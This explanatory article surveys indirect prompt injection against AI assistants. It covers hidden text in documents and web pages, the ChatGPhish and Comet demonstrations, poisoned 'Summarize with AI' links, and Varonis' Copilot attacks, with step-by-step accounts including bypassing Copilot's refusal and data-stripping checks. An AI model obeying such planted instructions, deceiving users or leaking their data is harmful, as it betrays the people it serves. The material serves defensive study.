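# How ordinary users unknowingly pass attackers' instructions to AI assistants

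## How a user comes to deliver someone else's instructions

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude. An outsider writes an instruction into a web page, a document or an email, and the assistant follows it when a user asks for help with that material. The attack works because the assistant's large language model, the program that produces its answers by predicting text, receives the user's request and the outside material as one sequence of text. Researchers first described the attack in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that it may never be completely fixed. A user who unknowingly brings an injected instruction to an assistant is called a carrier.

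### A summary that reversed the report

*Indirect Prompt Injection* (Repossi, 2025) describes a small demonstration with Microsoft's Copilot. Repossi prepared a business report in Word that described good results, opened it, and asked Copilot to summarise the key details for a presentation. Copilot answered that revenue and net profit were falling, the opposite of what the report said.

The cause was a short passage between the subtitle and the executive summary, in white type at font size 1. It was written to look like a reminder from the user, and it instructed the assistant to withhold the real figures, to present a gloomy picture, using invented figures if necessary, and not to mention the reminder.

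The user typed one ordinary request. Without showing the user, the software around the model then added the standing instructions of the provider (the company that builds or operates the assistant) and the text of the report. Repossi writes the procedure as a sum of system instructions, user query and external data. Converting the document to plain text removes font size and colour, so a white line one point high becomes as legible to the model as the title. The model received a single block of text written by the provider, the user and the report's author. It had to work out from wording and position which sentences were requests, and it treated the white line as one.

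Repossi played both attacker and user, with one document and one published answer, so the demonstration shows how the attack can happen but not how often it does. He does not mention reporting the problem to Microsoft or any fix. The choice of a summary as the task also matters, because people tend to ask for summaries of things they have not read, and only someone who had read the report would have caught the error at once.

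### Why the model cannot simply tell the two apart

An obvious fix would be to tell the software which text is a command and which is only material to read. Programmers have solved a similar problem in SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. Carelessly written websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into a form straight into an SQL command, so a visitor who typed SQL instead of a name could read or wreck the whole database. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with empty slots and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database engine can never run that text as a command.

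David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that no such cure exists for language models. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, and the parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the earlier ones, whoever wrote them. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs, where a candidate who hides a line of approval in the CV has turned data into an instruction. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark the data as data, or scan for attacks, but in his view these measures all try to add a distinction that the model itself does not make.

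*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes how providers usually use tags to divide the text stream into roles (the user, the model's own reasoning, the output of tools such as a web browser), each with a certain amount of authority. But the tags are also tokens in that stream, and the model has to learn to respect them. The paper traces successful injections to models mistaking one role for another. In one of its experiments, three models complied with requests they had no good reason to grant because the attacker had written the text in the style of the model's own reasoning. The pale line in Repossi's report, written as a note from the user, looks like an amateur version of the same technique.

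Not every planted line works. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions, many of them from competitions in which contestants try to subvert a model. In two of those competitions, only about 2% of the distinct entries succeeded. This is limited reassurance, since an attacker can easily try many wordings. David C warns against filters that block known phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an order. Damianakis and Psounis report broad agreement in the field that the problem can be contained but not solved, and OpenAI, discussing its Atlas browser, describes it as a long-term challenge comparable to online scams.

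Even perfect labels showing where each piece of text came from would not always tell an assistant whether to follow an instruction. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." If the user has asked for a summary, the sentence is part of what the assistant should describe. If the user has asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate instruction. Only the user's intention differs between the two cases, and the assistant has to infer it from a request that is often a few words long.

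### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses someone else's authority. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, collected statistics on its own use, so the staff had given it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save some debugging output in the billing file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing information was lost.

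Hardy could not blame the compiler's code, which had been correct when its programmers wrote it. The compiler worked with authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each task. An AI assistant is in much the same position. The user gives it access to a mailbox, a calendar or a folder of files. The content author (whoever wrote the page, file or message that contains the injected instruction) has no such access, but if the assistant follows the instruction, it uses the user's access for the content author's purpose.

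A classical confused deputy can be repaired. Hardy's remedy was to replace file names with "capabilities", references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it, so that knowing a file's name gives a user no power over it. David C, by contrast, calls the language model an "inherently confusable" deputy, and concludes that designers should stop looking for a single fix and limit the damage with ordinary software outside the model. David C recommends a simple rule from an online exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading mail from strangers would then have only the tools one would give a stranger. The rule is sound, but it would make an email assistant much less useful, because dealing with strangers' mail is a large part of what people want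 one for. David C adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

### Who writes, who types and who connects them

In the early accounts of prompt injection, the attacker was the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes an example in which a user orders a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The dealer would lose money if the chatbot complied.

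Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, studied prompt attacks by someone other than the user, which they named indirect prompt injection. They tested the attack on Bing Chat, then Microsoft's assistant, which could run in a sidebar of the Edge browser and read the page the user had open. They put instructions in a page's HTML comments, which browsers do not display, and the assistant followed them. In one session, the hidden text contained only a goal: to learn the user's real name without arousing suspicion. The researcher playing the user asked about tomorrow's weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's plans and work. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. Once it had the name, it urged the user to follow a link with the name encoded in it. Bing Chat then ended sessions when users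 typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed similar prompts when they were inside a page.

In these demonstrations, researchers played both attacker and user on a 2023 model, and they reported transcripts without success rates. Their email tests used a mock-up with prepared messages. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible and distinguished two roles that earlier accounts had combined. The content author writes the text but never uses the assistant. The carrier opens the page or file and asks the assistant about it. Neither is the familiar attacker who types hostile prompts into a chat window, and the carrier is usually the one harmed. The content author doesn't have to own the page. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an instruction hidden in a comment or review on someone else's site.

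Greshake and colleagues also sorted the ways in which an injection can arrive. Some are placed on web pages, where a search or a browser sidebar picks them up, and others are emailed to a chosen target. A third category, "user-driven injections", covers tricking people into entering the malicious prompt themselves. Their examples were a then-recent exploit that added text to whatever a visitor copied from a website, and posts that dare people to try a prompt written in a language they cannot read. The paper gives this category only a short paragraph, but it may be the most useful one for understanding how users carry attackers' instructions, because the user enters the prompt directly.

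### Where the text lands, and what the assistant can do with it

Whether the user pastes in an attacker's text matters because providers assign authority based on how text enters the conversation. Under the October 2025 *Model Spec*, instructions in the unquoted plain text of a user's message carry the user's authority, while quoted text, images and tool outputs carry none unless someone with authority delegates it. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, its Claude models should likewise treat instructions in shared documents, emails and search results as information, not commands. An assistant that fetches a poisoned page is therefore not supposed to obey its instructions, even if it sometimes does. If the user copies the same instructions into a message without quotation marks, they carry the user's authority under the *Model Spec*.

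OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes an example in which a user asks the assistant to summarise a pasted article on productivity, which ends with a request to search the user's email for sensitive data and forward the results. According to the *Model Spec*, the assistant should write the summary, point out the odd request and ask whether the user meant it. That is sensible, but it relies on the model noticing that the request is odd, and OpenAI stated in the same document that its production models did not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*.

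The research definitions have the same gap. Damianakis and Psounis call an injection direct when it is in the user's message and indirect when it is in the data, and they assume that the attacker in a direct injection is the user. Chang and colleagues exclude direct user instructions from indirect injection. Neither scheme fits well when a carrier pastes a poisoned paragraph, because an outsider wrote the words but they arrive with the user's authority.

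The damage depends on whether the assistant can only answer or can also act. OpenAI contrasts two users. One asks for help finding an apartment and gets a worse recommendation because one listing contains an injected instruction. The other asks an assistant to deal with the night's email, and it sends their bank statements to the attacker. The first user can still check the answer, but the assistant has already sent the second user's bank statements by the time any answer appears.

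Repossi sketches how the second kind could go unnoticed. A user asks for a summary of unread mail. One message looks like a promotion but contains hidden instructions. The assistant looks up the user's contacts, emails the list to an outsider, and then reports that there was one note about a meeting and one advertisement. Sending private data to an outsider in this way is called exfiltration, and this would be a covert success because the assistant's answer gives no sign of it.

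An assistant can leak private data even without an email tool. If its answers can include images from the web, an injected instruction can make it write private details into the address of an image on the attacker's server. The user's browser then sends those details to the server when it tries to load the image. Whether an answer can leak data therefore depends on how the surrounding software handles it.

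In everyday use, injected instructions reach an assistant by four main routes:

- **Link:** a user gives the assistant the address of a page to read, or clicks a prefilled link, a web address that opens the assistant with a prompt already entered in the user's turn.
- **Paste:** a user copies a passage or a recommended prompt from somewhere and puts it into the message box, along with anything its author tucked inside.
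- **File:** a user uploads or opens a document that someone else wrote, as in Repossi's demonstration, and asks a question about it.
- **Email:** a user asks for a summary of an inbox to which anyone who knows the address can add text.

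## Asking for a summary of a web page: the ChatGPhish demonstration

On 29 May 2026 the security company Permiso published *ChatGPhish*, an attack that begins when someone asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page. The name comes from phishing, in which a criminal poses as an organisation the victim trusts in order to steal passwords or money. In Permiso's demonstration, the attacker posed as OpenAI, and the false message appeared inside ChatGPT's answer.

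In the demonstration, the user opened a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used the Firefox browser's option to have ChatGPT summarise it. The page was a README, the introduction to a software project, and the researchers had added a few lines to it. The lines looked like a formatting rule requiring every answer to contain a normal summary followed by a notice about the user's account. ChatGPT summarised the project and then added a notice that a new device had joined the user's account, with a link to a website that stood in for the attacker's.

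The researchers then put the same kind of text near the bottom of the source code of an ordinary web page about Kosovo, to check that the result did not depend on GitHub. ChatGPT again produced a real summary with a false notice attached. Permiso does not blame Firefox, which only passes the page to ChatGPT. Permiso expects the same risk in other browser features that display a page's links and images without showing where they came from. Such features are becoming more common. For example, Slashdot's *ChatGPT Can Peek At Your Chrome Tabs Now* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated its Chrome extension in October 2026 so that ChatGPT can use information from a user's open tabs.

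The planted line in Repossi's Word report made Copilot falsify the summary. Permiso's text only told the model to add something to its answer, so the model could summarize the page correctly and still do what the attacker wanted. A user who checked the summary against the page would find nothing wrong with it.

The attack also relied on how ChatGPT's website displays answers. ChatGPT writes in Markdown, a notation that marks links and images with punctuation, and the website converts these into working links and images. According to Permiso, it did this even for addresses taken from the summarised page, and nothing on the screen showed that they came from an outsider. Permiso considers this a bigger problem than the injection itself. It is also easier to fix, because a website can label or disable a link from an outside page even if the model still follows planted instructions.

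### What the attacker gains from a link, a QR code or an image

The link is the simplest version, a one-click attack. A user who believes the notice clicks the link and lands on a page the attacker chose, which could be a copy of a login page. The user still has some protection, because hovering over the link shows the real address, the browser may block a known bad site, and a password manager may warn that the site is not the one it claims to be.

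Permiso's QR code version gets around those protections. The planted text made ChatGPT display a QR code image, stored on a server the researchers controlled, beside the same notice about a new device. Anyone who scanned the code would open the attacker's page on a phone. The address never appears as text on the computer, so neither the user nor the company's security software can inspect it there. The drawback for the attacker is that scanning a code with a phone is more trouble for the user than clicking a link.

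The remote image is a zero-click attack, which requires nothing from the user beyond normal use of the assistant. When ChatGPT displays an answer containing a picture from the attacker's server, the user's browser requests the picture, and the server records the request. Permiso's logs included the user's IP address (which identifies the internet connection), the browser type, the exact time and, where available, the page that made the request.

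The gain is modest, because any website gets most of this information about its visitors anyway. But GitHub does not share its visitor logs with a README's author, so the image lets the author learn that a particular person read the page through ChatGPT, and when. Permiso suggests that an attacker could use this to prepare a more targeted attack.

In 2023, an older and much worse form of the image trick could leak details of ChatGPT conversations through image addresses, as Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* describes. OpenAI responded by having the website check whether an image was safe before displaying it. Willison (2023) called the fix half-baked, partly because the iPhone app did not yet have it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes newer safeguards. OpenAI explains elsewhere that one of them,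 Safe Url, looks for cases in which something the assistant learned in the conversation would reach a third party, and then blocks the transfer or asks the user. Permiso's image may have got through because its fixed address contained nothing from the conversation for such a check to find.

### Why the notice is more convincing in ChatGPT than on the page

Someone who came across the notice on the GitHub page would probably find it absurd, because someone writing a software project's introduction has no way of knowing which devices use the reader's ChatGPT account. The same notice is plausible in ChatGPT's window, because OpenAI runs that account and could well send a warning about it. Permiso calls this a transfer of trust from the assistant to an outsider's words. The notice is also more convincing because it has the same typeface and layout as everything else ChatGPT writes and appears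 below an accurate summary.

The user also never sees the planted lines, which are worded as orders to an AI and would make most people suspicious. ChatGPT carried out the orders and displayed only the result. ChatGPhish is the opposite of a covert success because the attacker needs the user to see the resulting notice.

An ordinary phishing email has to get past spam filters and a reader who may be trained to spot suspicious messages, but the ChatGPhish notice appears in an answer the user has just asked for. Permiso showed something similar with Copilot's email summaries in March 2026, but argues that browsing exposes people to far more outside text than their inbox does.

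This argument depends on how people would react, which Permiso did not test. It published screenshots and server logs from its own runs but no success rate, and it sells security products. Two criminal campaigns provide better evidence that people's trust in ChatGPT is useful to attackers. Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing*, reported that attackers had built a customised chatbot called "Plus 5.6" on the real ChatGPT website. It sent visitors to a fake security check that tricked them into running a harmful command on their own computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign* describes how attackers used a page at a genuine ChatGPT address to claim that the service was down and urge people to download an app, which was malware. Most scanning tools treated the page as safe because of its address.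 Neither campaign used an injected instruction, but both relied on people trusting what they see on ChatGPT's site.

A summary can also lead a user to grant access. The Hacker News (2026) mentions WebPromptTrap, an attack on the open-source browser BrowserOS. Hidden instructions in a normal-looking article made the AI summary persuade users to approve an authorisation step. The developers fixed the flaw in version 0.32.0.

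eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) recommends not asking ChatGPT to summarise web pages at all, or summarising only pages from trusted sites. The first option gives up a useful feature, and the second would not have helped on GitHub, a reputable site where anyone can publish. eWeek also makes the more practical suggestion of treating links, images and QR codes in a summary as untrusted until the user can verify the source. Users can be stricter about account warnings, because a summary of someone else's web page should not contain news about the user's account.

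### OpenAI's response

Permiso reported the problem on 29 April 2026 through Bugcrowd, a service that collects reports of security flaws on behalf of companies. The next day OpenAI marked the report "Not Reproducible", saying it could not reproduce the behaviour from the details provided. On 1 May Permiso sent a fuller version with screenshots and clearer steps, which OpenAI classed first as "Not Applicable" and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso asked for clarification on 7 May, but Andi Ahmeti, the researcher who found the flaw, got no answer, according to *Уязвимость ChatGPhish позволяет использовать ChatGPT для фишинговых атак* (2026), a report in the Russian security magazine Хакер.

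The "duplicate" label suggests that OpenAI already knew about this problem or a similar one, but it does not show that OpenAI had fixed it. Permiso's timeline ends with publication and lists no fix, and Хакер described the flaw as still open on 1 June. Without later confirmation of a fix from OpenAI or Permiso, it is safest to assume that the flaw is still open.

### The same request in a browser that can act

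ChatGPhish needs a person to complete the attack, at least if the attacker wants a password. An attack demonstrated the previous summer did not. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib examined Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet's assistant can open pages, read them and fill in forms for the user on every site where the user has logged in.

The user in this demonstration visited a post on the discussion site Reddit and clicked Comet's button for summarising the page. One of the comments contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader chooses to reveal it. The assistant read them and carried them out:

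1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and found their email address.
2. It started to log in with that address, so that Perplexity emailed the user a one-time code.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user had already logged in, and read the code.
4. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment.

The attacker could then use the two to take over the Perplexity account. After the first click, the user did nothing more.

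Browsers have long had rules that stop one website from reading what another displays, so a script on Reddit cannot read Gmail. Those rules did not help here, because the request to open Gmail came from the user's own assistant, with the user's access. This is another example of Hardy's confused deputy. The person who wrote the comment did not need to persuade anyone or write any code.

Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building a similar assistant at the time, so they had a commercial reason to look for faults in Comet. But Perplexity acknowledged the flaw. It put in a first fix on 27 July 2025, two days after the report, but Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. On 13 August the flaw appeared fixed, and Brave published its findings a week later. Brave then added a note saying further testing had shown that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt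 with this kind of attack. In October Brave reported more flaws in AI browsers, and Willison (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the companies had fixed them.

Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, reported in June 2026 that the security company LayerX had bypassed the safeguards of several AI browsers, including Comet and OpenAI's Atlas. LayerX used a web page presented as a puzzle game in which wrong answers score points. An assistant that accepted these rules became easier to steer towards the user's login details. According to the Chinese trade journalist 文少 (2026), in *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险*, OpenAI fixed Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and Anthropic changed its Chrome extension for Claude, but LayerX found that the change did not solve the problem.

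Brave's main suggestion was to give an assistant less power while it does simple jobs. A browser does not need access to someone's email to summarise a Reddit discussion. Brave also wanted browsers to keep the user's request separate from the page, check each planned action against that request, and ask the user before any sensitive step. Sahib later wrote in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI had adopted several of Brave's recommendations in Atlas. Limiting the assistant's power follows the same logic as David C's rule on privileges. It is the most convincing suggestion because Comet could not have read the code without access to Gmail during the summary, though it could still have produced a misleading answer.

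### How many real pages contain such instructions

Permiso and Brave wrote the attacks they demonstrated. To find attacks already on the web, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations of "ignore previous instructions", and added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The search produced 31,206 matches. Two reviewers then removed tutorials, news articles and other texts that merely discuss prompt injection, often judging groups of similar matches together.

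After filtering, a study published in April 2026 found 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The Common Crawl data, which better shows how common injections are, had 9,676 affected pages, or roughly one in 124,000. Those pages came from only 285 hosts, so a typical reader will rarely see an injection, but a regular visitor to certain sites may see them all the time. Most of the injections were near-copies of each other, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the total.

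| Apparent aim | Injections | What the text typically asks the AI to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system | 8,894 | Return random numbers or repeat nonsense |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | Refrain from training on the page or reusing a profile |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word that gives the machine away |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop its task and do something else |
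| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | Praise a product, cite the page, favour a job candidate |
| Steal data | 13 | Reveal its standing instructions or other secrets |

The figures add up to more than the total because one text can have several aims.

Many of these texts are plainly not criminal. A website owner who writes that AI companies may not train on a page is stating a wish, and a forum that asks AI visitors to include a telltale word is trying to keep out bots. Even the largest group, which Khodayari and colleagues class as offensive, consists mostly of attempts to make AI produce rubbish, aimed mainly at programs that collect web pages in bulk. Site operators put up 78% of all the injections. Attempts to steal data were very rare, and only 1.4% of injections were in readers' comments, like the one in the Comet demonstration. One would expect to find more of these comment injections on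 social media, which Common Crawl covers poorly.

Of the ten most widespread templates, the one most like ChatGPhish was an instruction to the AI to send its user to a different website. It appeared on 359 pages of a single host. It is unclear from the wording alone whether that website was harmful.

A careful reader would have seen very few of these texts. About 70% were in places browsers do not display, such as comments in the page's code, descriptions meant for search engines, and headers, which are lines a server sends before the page itself. About half of all the injections were in headers, which do not appear even in the page's source code. The researchers loaded the remaining pages in January 2026 and found another 2,703 injections concealed by colour, size or position. Only 236 were visible. The count of concealed injections may be slightly too high because it includes low-contrast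 text that someone with good eyesight could perhaps read, but the 70% figure does not depend on such judgements.

Hidden text on a web page does not always reach the assistant. If a summary button sends only the page's visible text, the model never receives a planted header. Some products, however, also send hidden text. Greshake's team showed in 2023 that Bing Chat read and obeyed comments in a page's code. Users cannot easily tell which kind of product they have, even by reading the page closely.

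Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They presented pages containing 100 different injections in four formats and asked 13 models to summarise each version, making 5,200 requests. When the page came as plain text, the models followed the injection in 3.9% of cases, and the smallest models did so in 8%. When the page's code or layout was preserved, the rate was about 1% or less, partly because some pages were too long for the models to process. Closed commercial models followed the injection in only 5 of 800 attempts and pointed it out about a quarter of the time. In six cases across the study, however, a model identified the injection and still followed it.

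These rates probably underestimate what a skilled attacker could do. Nearly all the texts contained orders to abandon the model's task, which openly conflicts with the user's request. Permiso's formatting rule didn't conflict with the request, and it worked on ChatGPT. A search for known phrases might also miss a rule like that, since it misses unusual wording, most other languages and text inside images. Khodayari and colleagues therefore describe their count as a minimum. The count is also more than a year old, and they cite Google's finding that malicious injections on the web rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

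## Links that carry a ready-made prompt: "Summarize with AI" buttons and the Copilot link attacks

An instruction planted in a web page reaches the assistant as part of the material the user wants summarised, and providers train their models not to take orders from such material. A prefilled link gets around this. The link opens an assistant with a prompt already in the message box, so whoever wrote the link also wrote the user's message. A harmless one looks like this:

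`chatgpt.com/?q=How%20long%20should%20I%20boil%20an%20egg`

The part before the question mark is ChatGPT's ordinary address. The part after it contains the parameters, which are named values that the browser passes to the website. This link has one parameter, q (for "query"), and its value is the prompt. Each %20 stands for a space, because web addresses cannot contain spaces. In a February 2026 study of such links, Microsoft listed the same pattern for Copilot, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. The prompt can also be much longer than the one in this example. Anthropic cuts off prompts in links to its Claude desktop app only after about 14,000 characters, which is more than 2,000 words of English.

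This feature exists to save typing. Pureinfotech's *How to make ChatGPT the default search engine on Firefox* describes one common use, in which the user gives Firefox a ChatGPT address with a placeholder after "q=" and Firefox replaces the placeholder with whatever the user types in the address bar. OpenAI offers a Chrome extension that does much the same. Anthropic suggests putting prefilled links for Claude Code, its programming assistant, in monitoring alerts and in instructions for handling outages, so that an engineer can start with a suitable question.

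In these examples the user or a colleague wrote the prompt, but the assistant cannot tell who wrote it. *Reprompt*, an account by the security company Varonis of an attack on Copilot, explains that Copilot handled the word "Hello" in a link exactly as if the user had typed it and pressed Enter. Under the rule for unquoted text in OpenAI's *Model Spec*, such a prompt has the user's authority, so an assistant that obeys it may well be following its provider's rules.

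Some products only fill in the message box and wait for the user to press Enter. Others send the prompt as soon as the page loads, so the user has no chance to read it first.

### Buttons that tell the assistant to remember a company

Many websites now have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the reader's assistant with a request to summarise the page. Microsoft's security researchers found that some companies also used the button's link to tell the assistant to remember them as trusted sources.

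The researchers looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. A typical prompt told the assistant to summarize an article and remember the website as an authority on the subject. The most aggressive ones were meant to put a whole advertisement, including the product's features, into the assistant's memory. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning and compares it to adware and to the tricks companies use to rise in search results. Some of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on web pages had a similar aim, but those did not arrive in the user's turn.

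The request can outlast the conversation because many assistants now save facts about the user, such as a preferred writing style or a current project, and use them in later conversations. Microsoft demonstrated this with a fictitious productivity website, and The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the screenshots. After a click on the button, the assistant's saved memories included an entry under "Interests" that described the website as the user's preferred source of productivity advice. A user who found that entry months later could easily mistake it for a preference of their own.

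A recommendation for a productivity blog does little harm, but the same mechanism can store more harmful instructions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on the memory of AI agents, describes a hypothetical web page that tells an agent to remember that its user prefers to skip two-factor verification, the extra code many services require at login. The agent saves this as a preference and skips the step in every later session. A link could deliver the same instruction.

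Website owners don't need to write these prompts themselves. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Finds “Summarize with AI” Prompts Manipulating Chatbot Recommendations* (2026) names two ready-made tools: CiteMET, which supplies code for adding the buttons to a website, and AI Share Button URL Creator, which generates the links. According to Microsoft, such tools are freely available, and their makers advertise them as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". SEO, or search engine optimisation, means getting a website to appear higher in search results. Plugins can also add the buttons without any programming. The companies Microsoft identified included food and recipe sites, and some of their owners may have seen the button as ordinary marketing.

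Microsoft counted attempts but published no figures for how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant saved the request, or how often a saved entry changed a later recommendation. It does say that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its demonstration ends with the entry saved in memory and doesn't show any effect on a later recommendation. Its examples of serious harm are hypothetical, including one in which a finance chief commits millions to a supplier because of a poisoned recommendation.

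The count is probably too low, because Microsoft looked at links sent by email and readers usually come across these buttons on web pages.

Microsoft has added protections to Copilot and could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. It describes this work as ongoing and does not say that Copilot is immune. Its study does not report whether other providers have fixed the problem.

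### Three one-click attacks on Copilot

The companies in Microsoft's study wanted the assistant to speak well of them. Attackers can also use a link to target the user's data, as Varonis showed in 2026 with three attacks on Copilot that each needed a single click.

| | Reprompt | SearchLeak | CoSnitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Copilot Personal, the consumer version | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search | Copilot Personal |
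| What the click set off | Copilot sent personal details to an outside server, which replied with requests for more | Copilot searched the user's work email and put what it found in an image address | Copilot searched connected apps and sent out the results |
| Data exposed | Name, location, history of opened files, past conversations | Email, login codes, calendar, company files | Gmail, Google Drive, OneDrive, calendar, past conversations, saved memories |
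| Reported to Microsoft | 31 August 2025 | Date not published | December 2025 |
| Fixed | 13 January 2026 | By 4 June 2026 | 18 August 2026 |

In Reprompt, an attack demonstrated by Varonis, the link opened Copilot in the victim's logged-in session and ran the prompt at once. The prompt made Copilot request a web address on the researchers' server that contained the user's details, which were then recorded in the server's log. Copilot usually refused to open an address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address first. The researchers got past the refusal by disguising the request as a puzzle. They got past the data removal by having Copilot do everything twice, because the check covered only the first request. In a test with a made-up secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase the first time and sent it the second time.

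The server then sent back further instructions, and Copilot followed them. These were separate requests for the user's location, everything Copilot had learned about the user, and a summary of the last conversation. The attack kept running after the user closed the chat, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). Varonis reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it in its first monthly security update of the year, according to iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack*. Red Hot Cyber gives the dates of the report and the fix.

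Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on a workplace Copilot tool that lets employees search their company's emails, meetings and files. The researchers' prompt told Copilot to find an email and put its subject line into the address of an image. Microsoft's software was supposed to turn any such image into harmless text, but it did so only once the answer was complete. By then, the browser had already tried to load the image.

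Another obstacle was that the page could load images only from approved websites. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was one of them, and its image search fetches a picture from any address it receives. The request therefore went to Bing, and Bing's server passed the subject line on to the attacker.

The demonstration extracted only an email subject line, but many services put login codes there. Varonis argues that an attacker could have reached anything the employee had permission to open, such as salary records or acquisition plans. Microsoft rated the flaw critical in *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) and announced on 4 June that it had already fixed it. Varonis published its account on 15 June.

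Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes an undocumented parameter that made a Copilot link send its prompt immediately. By then, an ordinary prefilled link only filled in the message box, and the user still had to press Enter. The researchers learned about the parameter by asking Copilot why a link could not run a prompt by itself, then asking follow-up questions about each answer. While explaining which parameters Microsoft had disabled, Copilot named one that still worked.

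The data at risk depended on what the user had connected to Copilot. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a plain-text password from a connected Gmail account. In another, it used the feature that opens web pages for summarising to send the latest sender's address to an outside server. Varonis also found that, while producing an ordinary summary of a page, Copilot could save instructions hidden in that page to its memory. They stay there until the user deletes them, even if the user changes their password.

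Microsoft says it has fully fixed CoSnitch and that users don't need to do anything. It credits three people, one of them a Microsoft employee, with finding the flaw. A criminal could have found it too, but neither Microsoft nor Varonis knows of any real attack that used it.

Varonis sells data security products, so it has an interest in making such flaws sound alarming. Still, the evidence is stronger than in the ChatGPhish case, because Microsoft accepted and fixed all three flaws. The other two also show no sign of real victims. *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (Malwarebytes, 2026) found no evidence of real attacks as of January, and Microsoft's SearchLeak notice records none.

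### Why one patch was not enough

Varonis reported CoSnitch, a different one-click attack on Copilot Personal, in December 2025, before Microsoft patched Reprompt in January. The dates therefore don't suggest that Microsoft fixed CoSnitch and then reintroduced it. The attack remained possible for seven months after the Reprompt patch. SearchLeak affected a different product. Varonis had said that Reprompt did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and its researchers were surprised when the same way of running a prompt from a link worked in Enterprise Search.

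In all three attacks, the link put the attacker's words in the user's turn, and another feature then sent the data out. Reprompt and CoSnitch used Copilot's ability to open web addresses, while SearchLeak used an image and Bing's image search. A company can block one of these routes and leave others open, because any feature that loads something from the internet may be able to send data with it. Microsoft does not explain in its notices what it changed, so it is hard to judge how far its fixes go beyond the attacks Varonis reported.

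Blocking attacks that arrive through links looks easier, because an assistant can hold a link's prompt until the user presses a button to send it. Anthropic made this change after researchers found that the Claude desktop app automatically sent prompts from links. According to Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme*, versions from 1.1.2321 onwards fill in the prompt and wait for the user to send it.

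Waiting for the user to press Enter only helps if they can see the whole prompt. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) described a prefilled link to Claude's website that showed an ordinary request in the message box and hid further instructions there. When the user pressed Enter, Claude received both. Anthropic has fixed this flaw as well.

Varonis recommends that providers treat text from a link as untrusted, even though it appears in the message box. This would be a better fix, and it follows David C's rule on privileges. An assistant could answer a question from a link without opening the user's mailbox or saving anything to memory. Someone who uses ChatGPT as a search engine would hardly notice the difference. This limit would be more disruptive for Enterprise Search, because searching the user's email is a large part of what it does. There, the provider could at least ask the user to confirm a search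 that came from a link.

### Does it help to check the link?

Microsoft advises people to hover over a link before clicking to see where it leads. This is standard advice against phishing, where the link usually leads to a fake website. But the Reprompt link led to the real Copilot website, so even a user trained to check every link's domain would have found nothing wrong with it. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) points out that automatic filters have a similar difficulty with SearchLeak.

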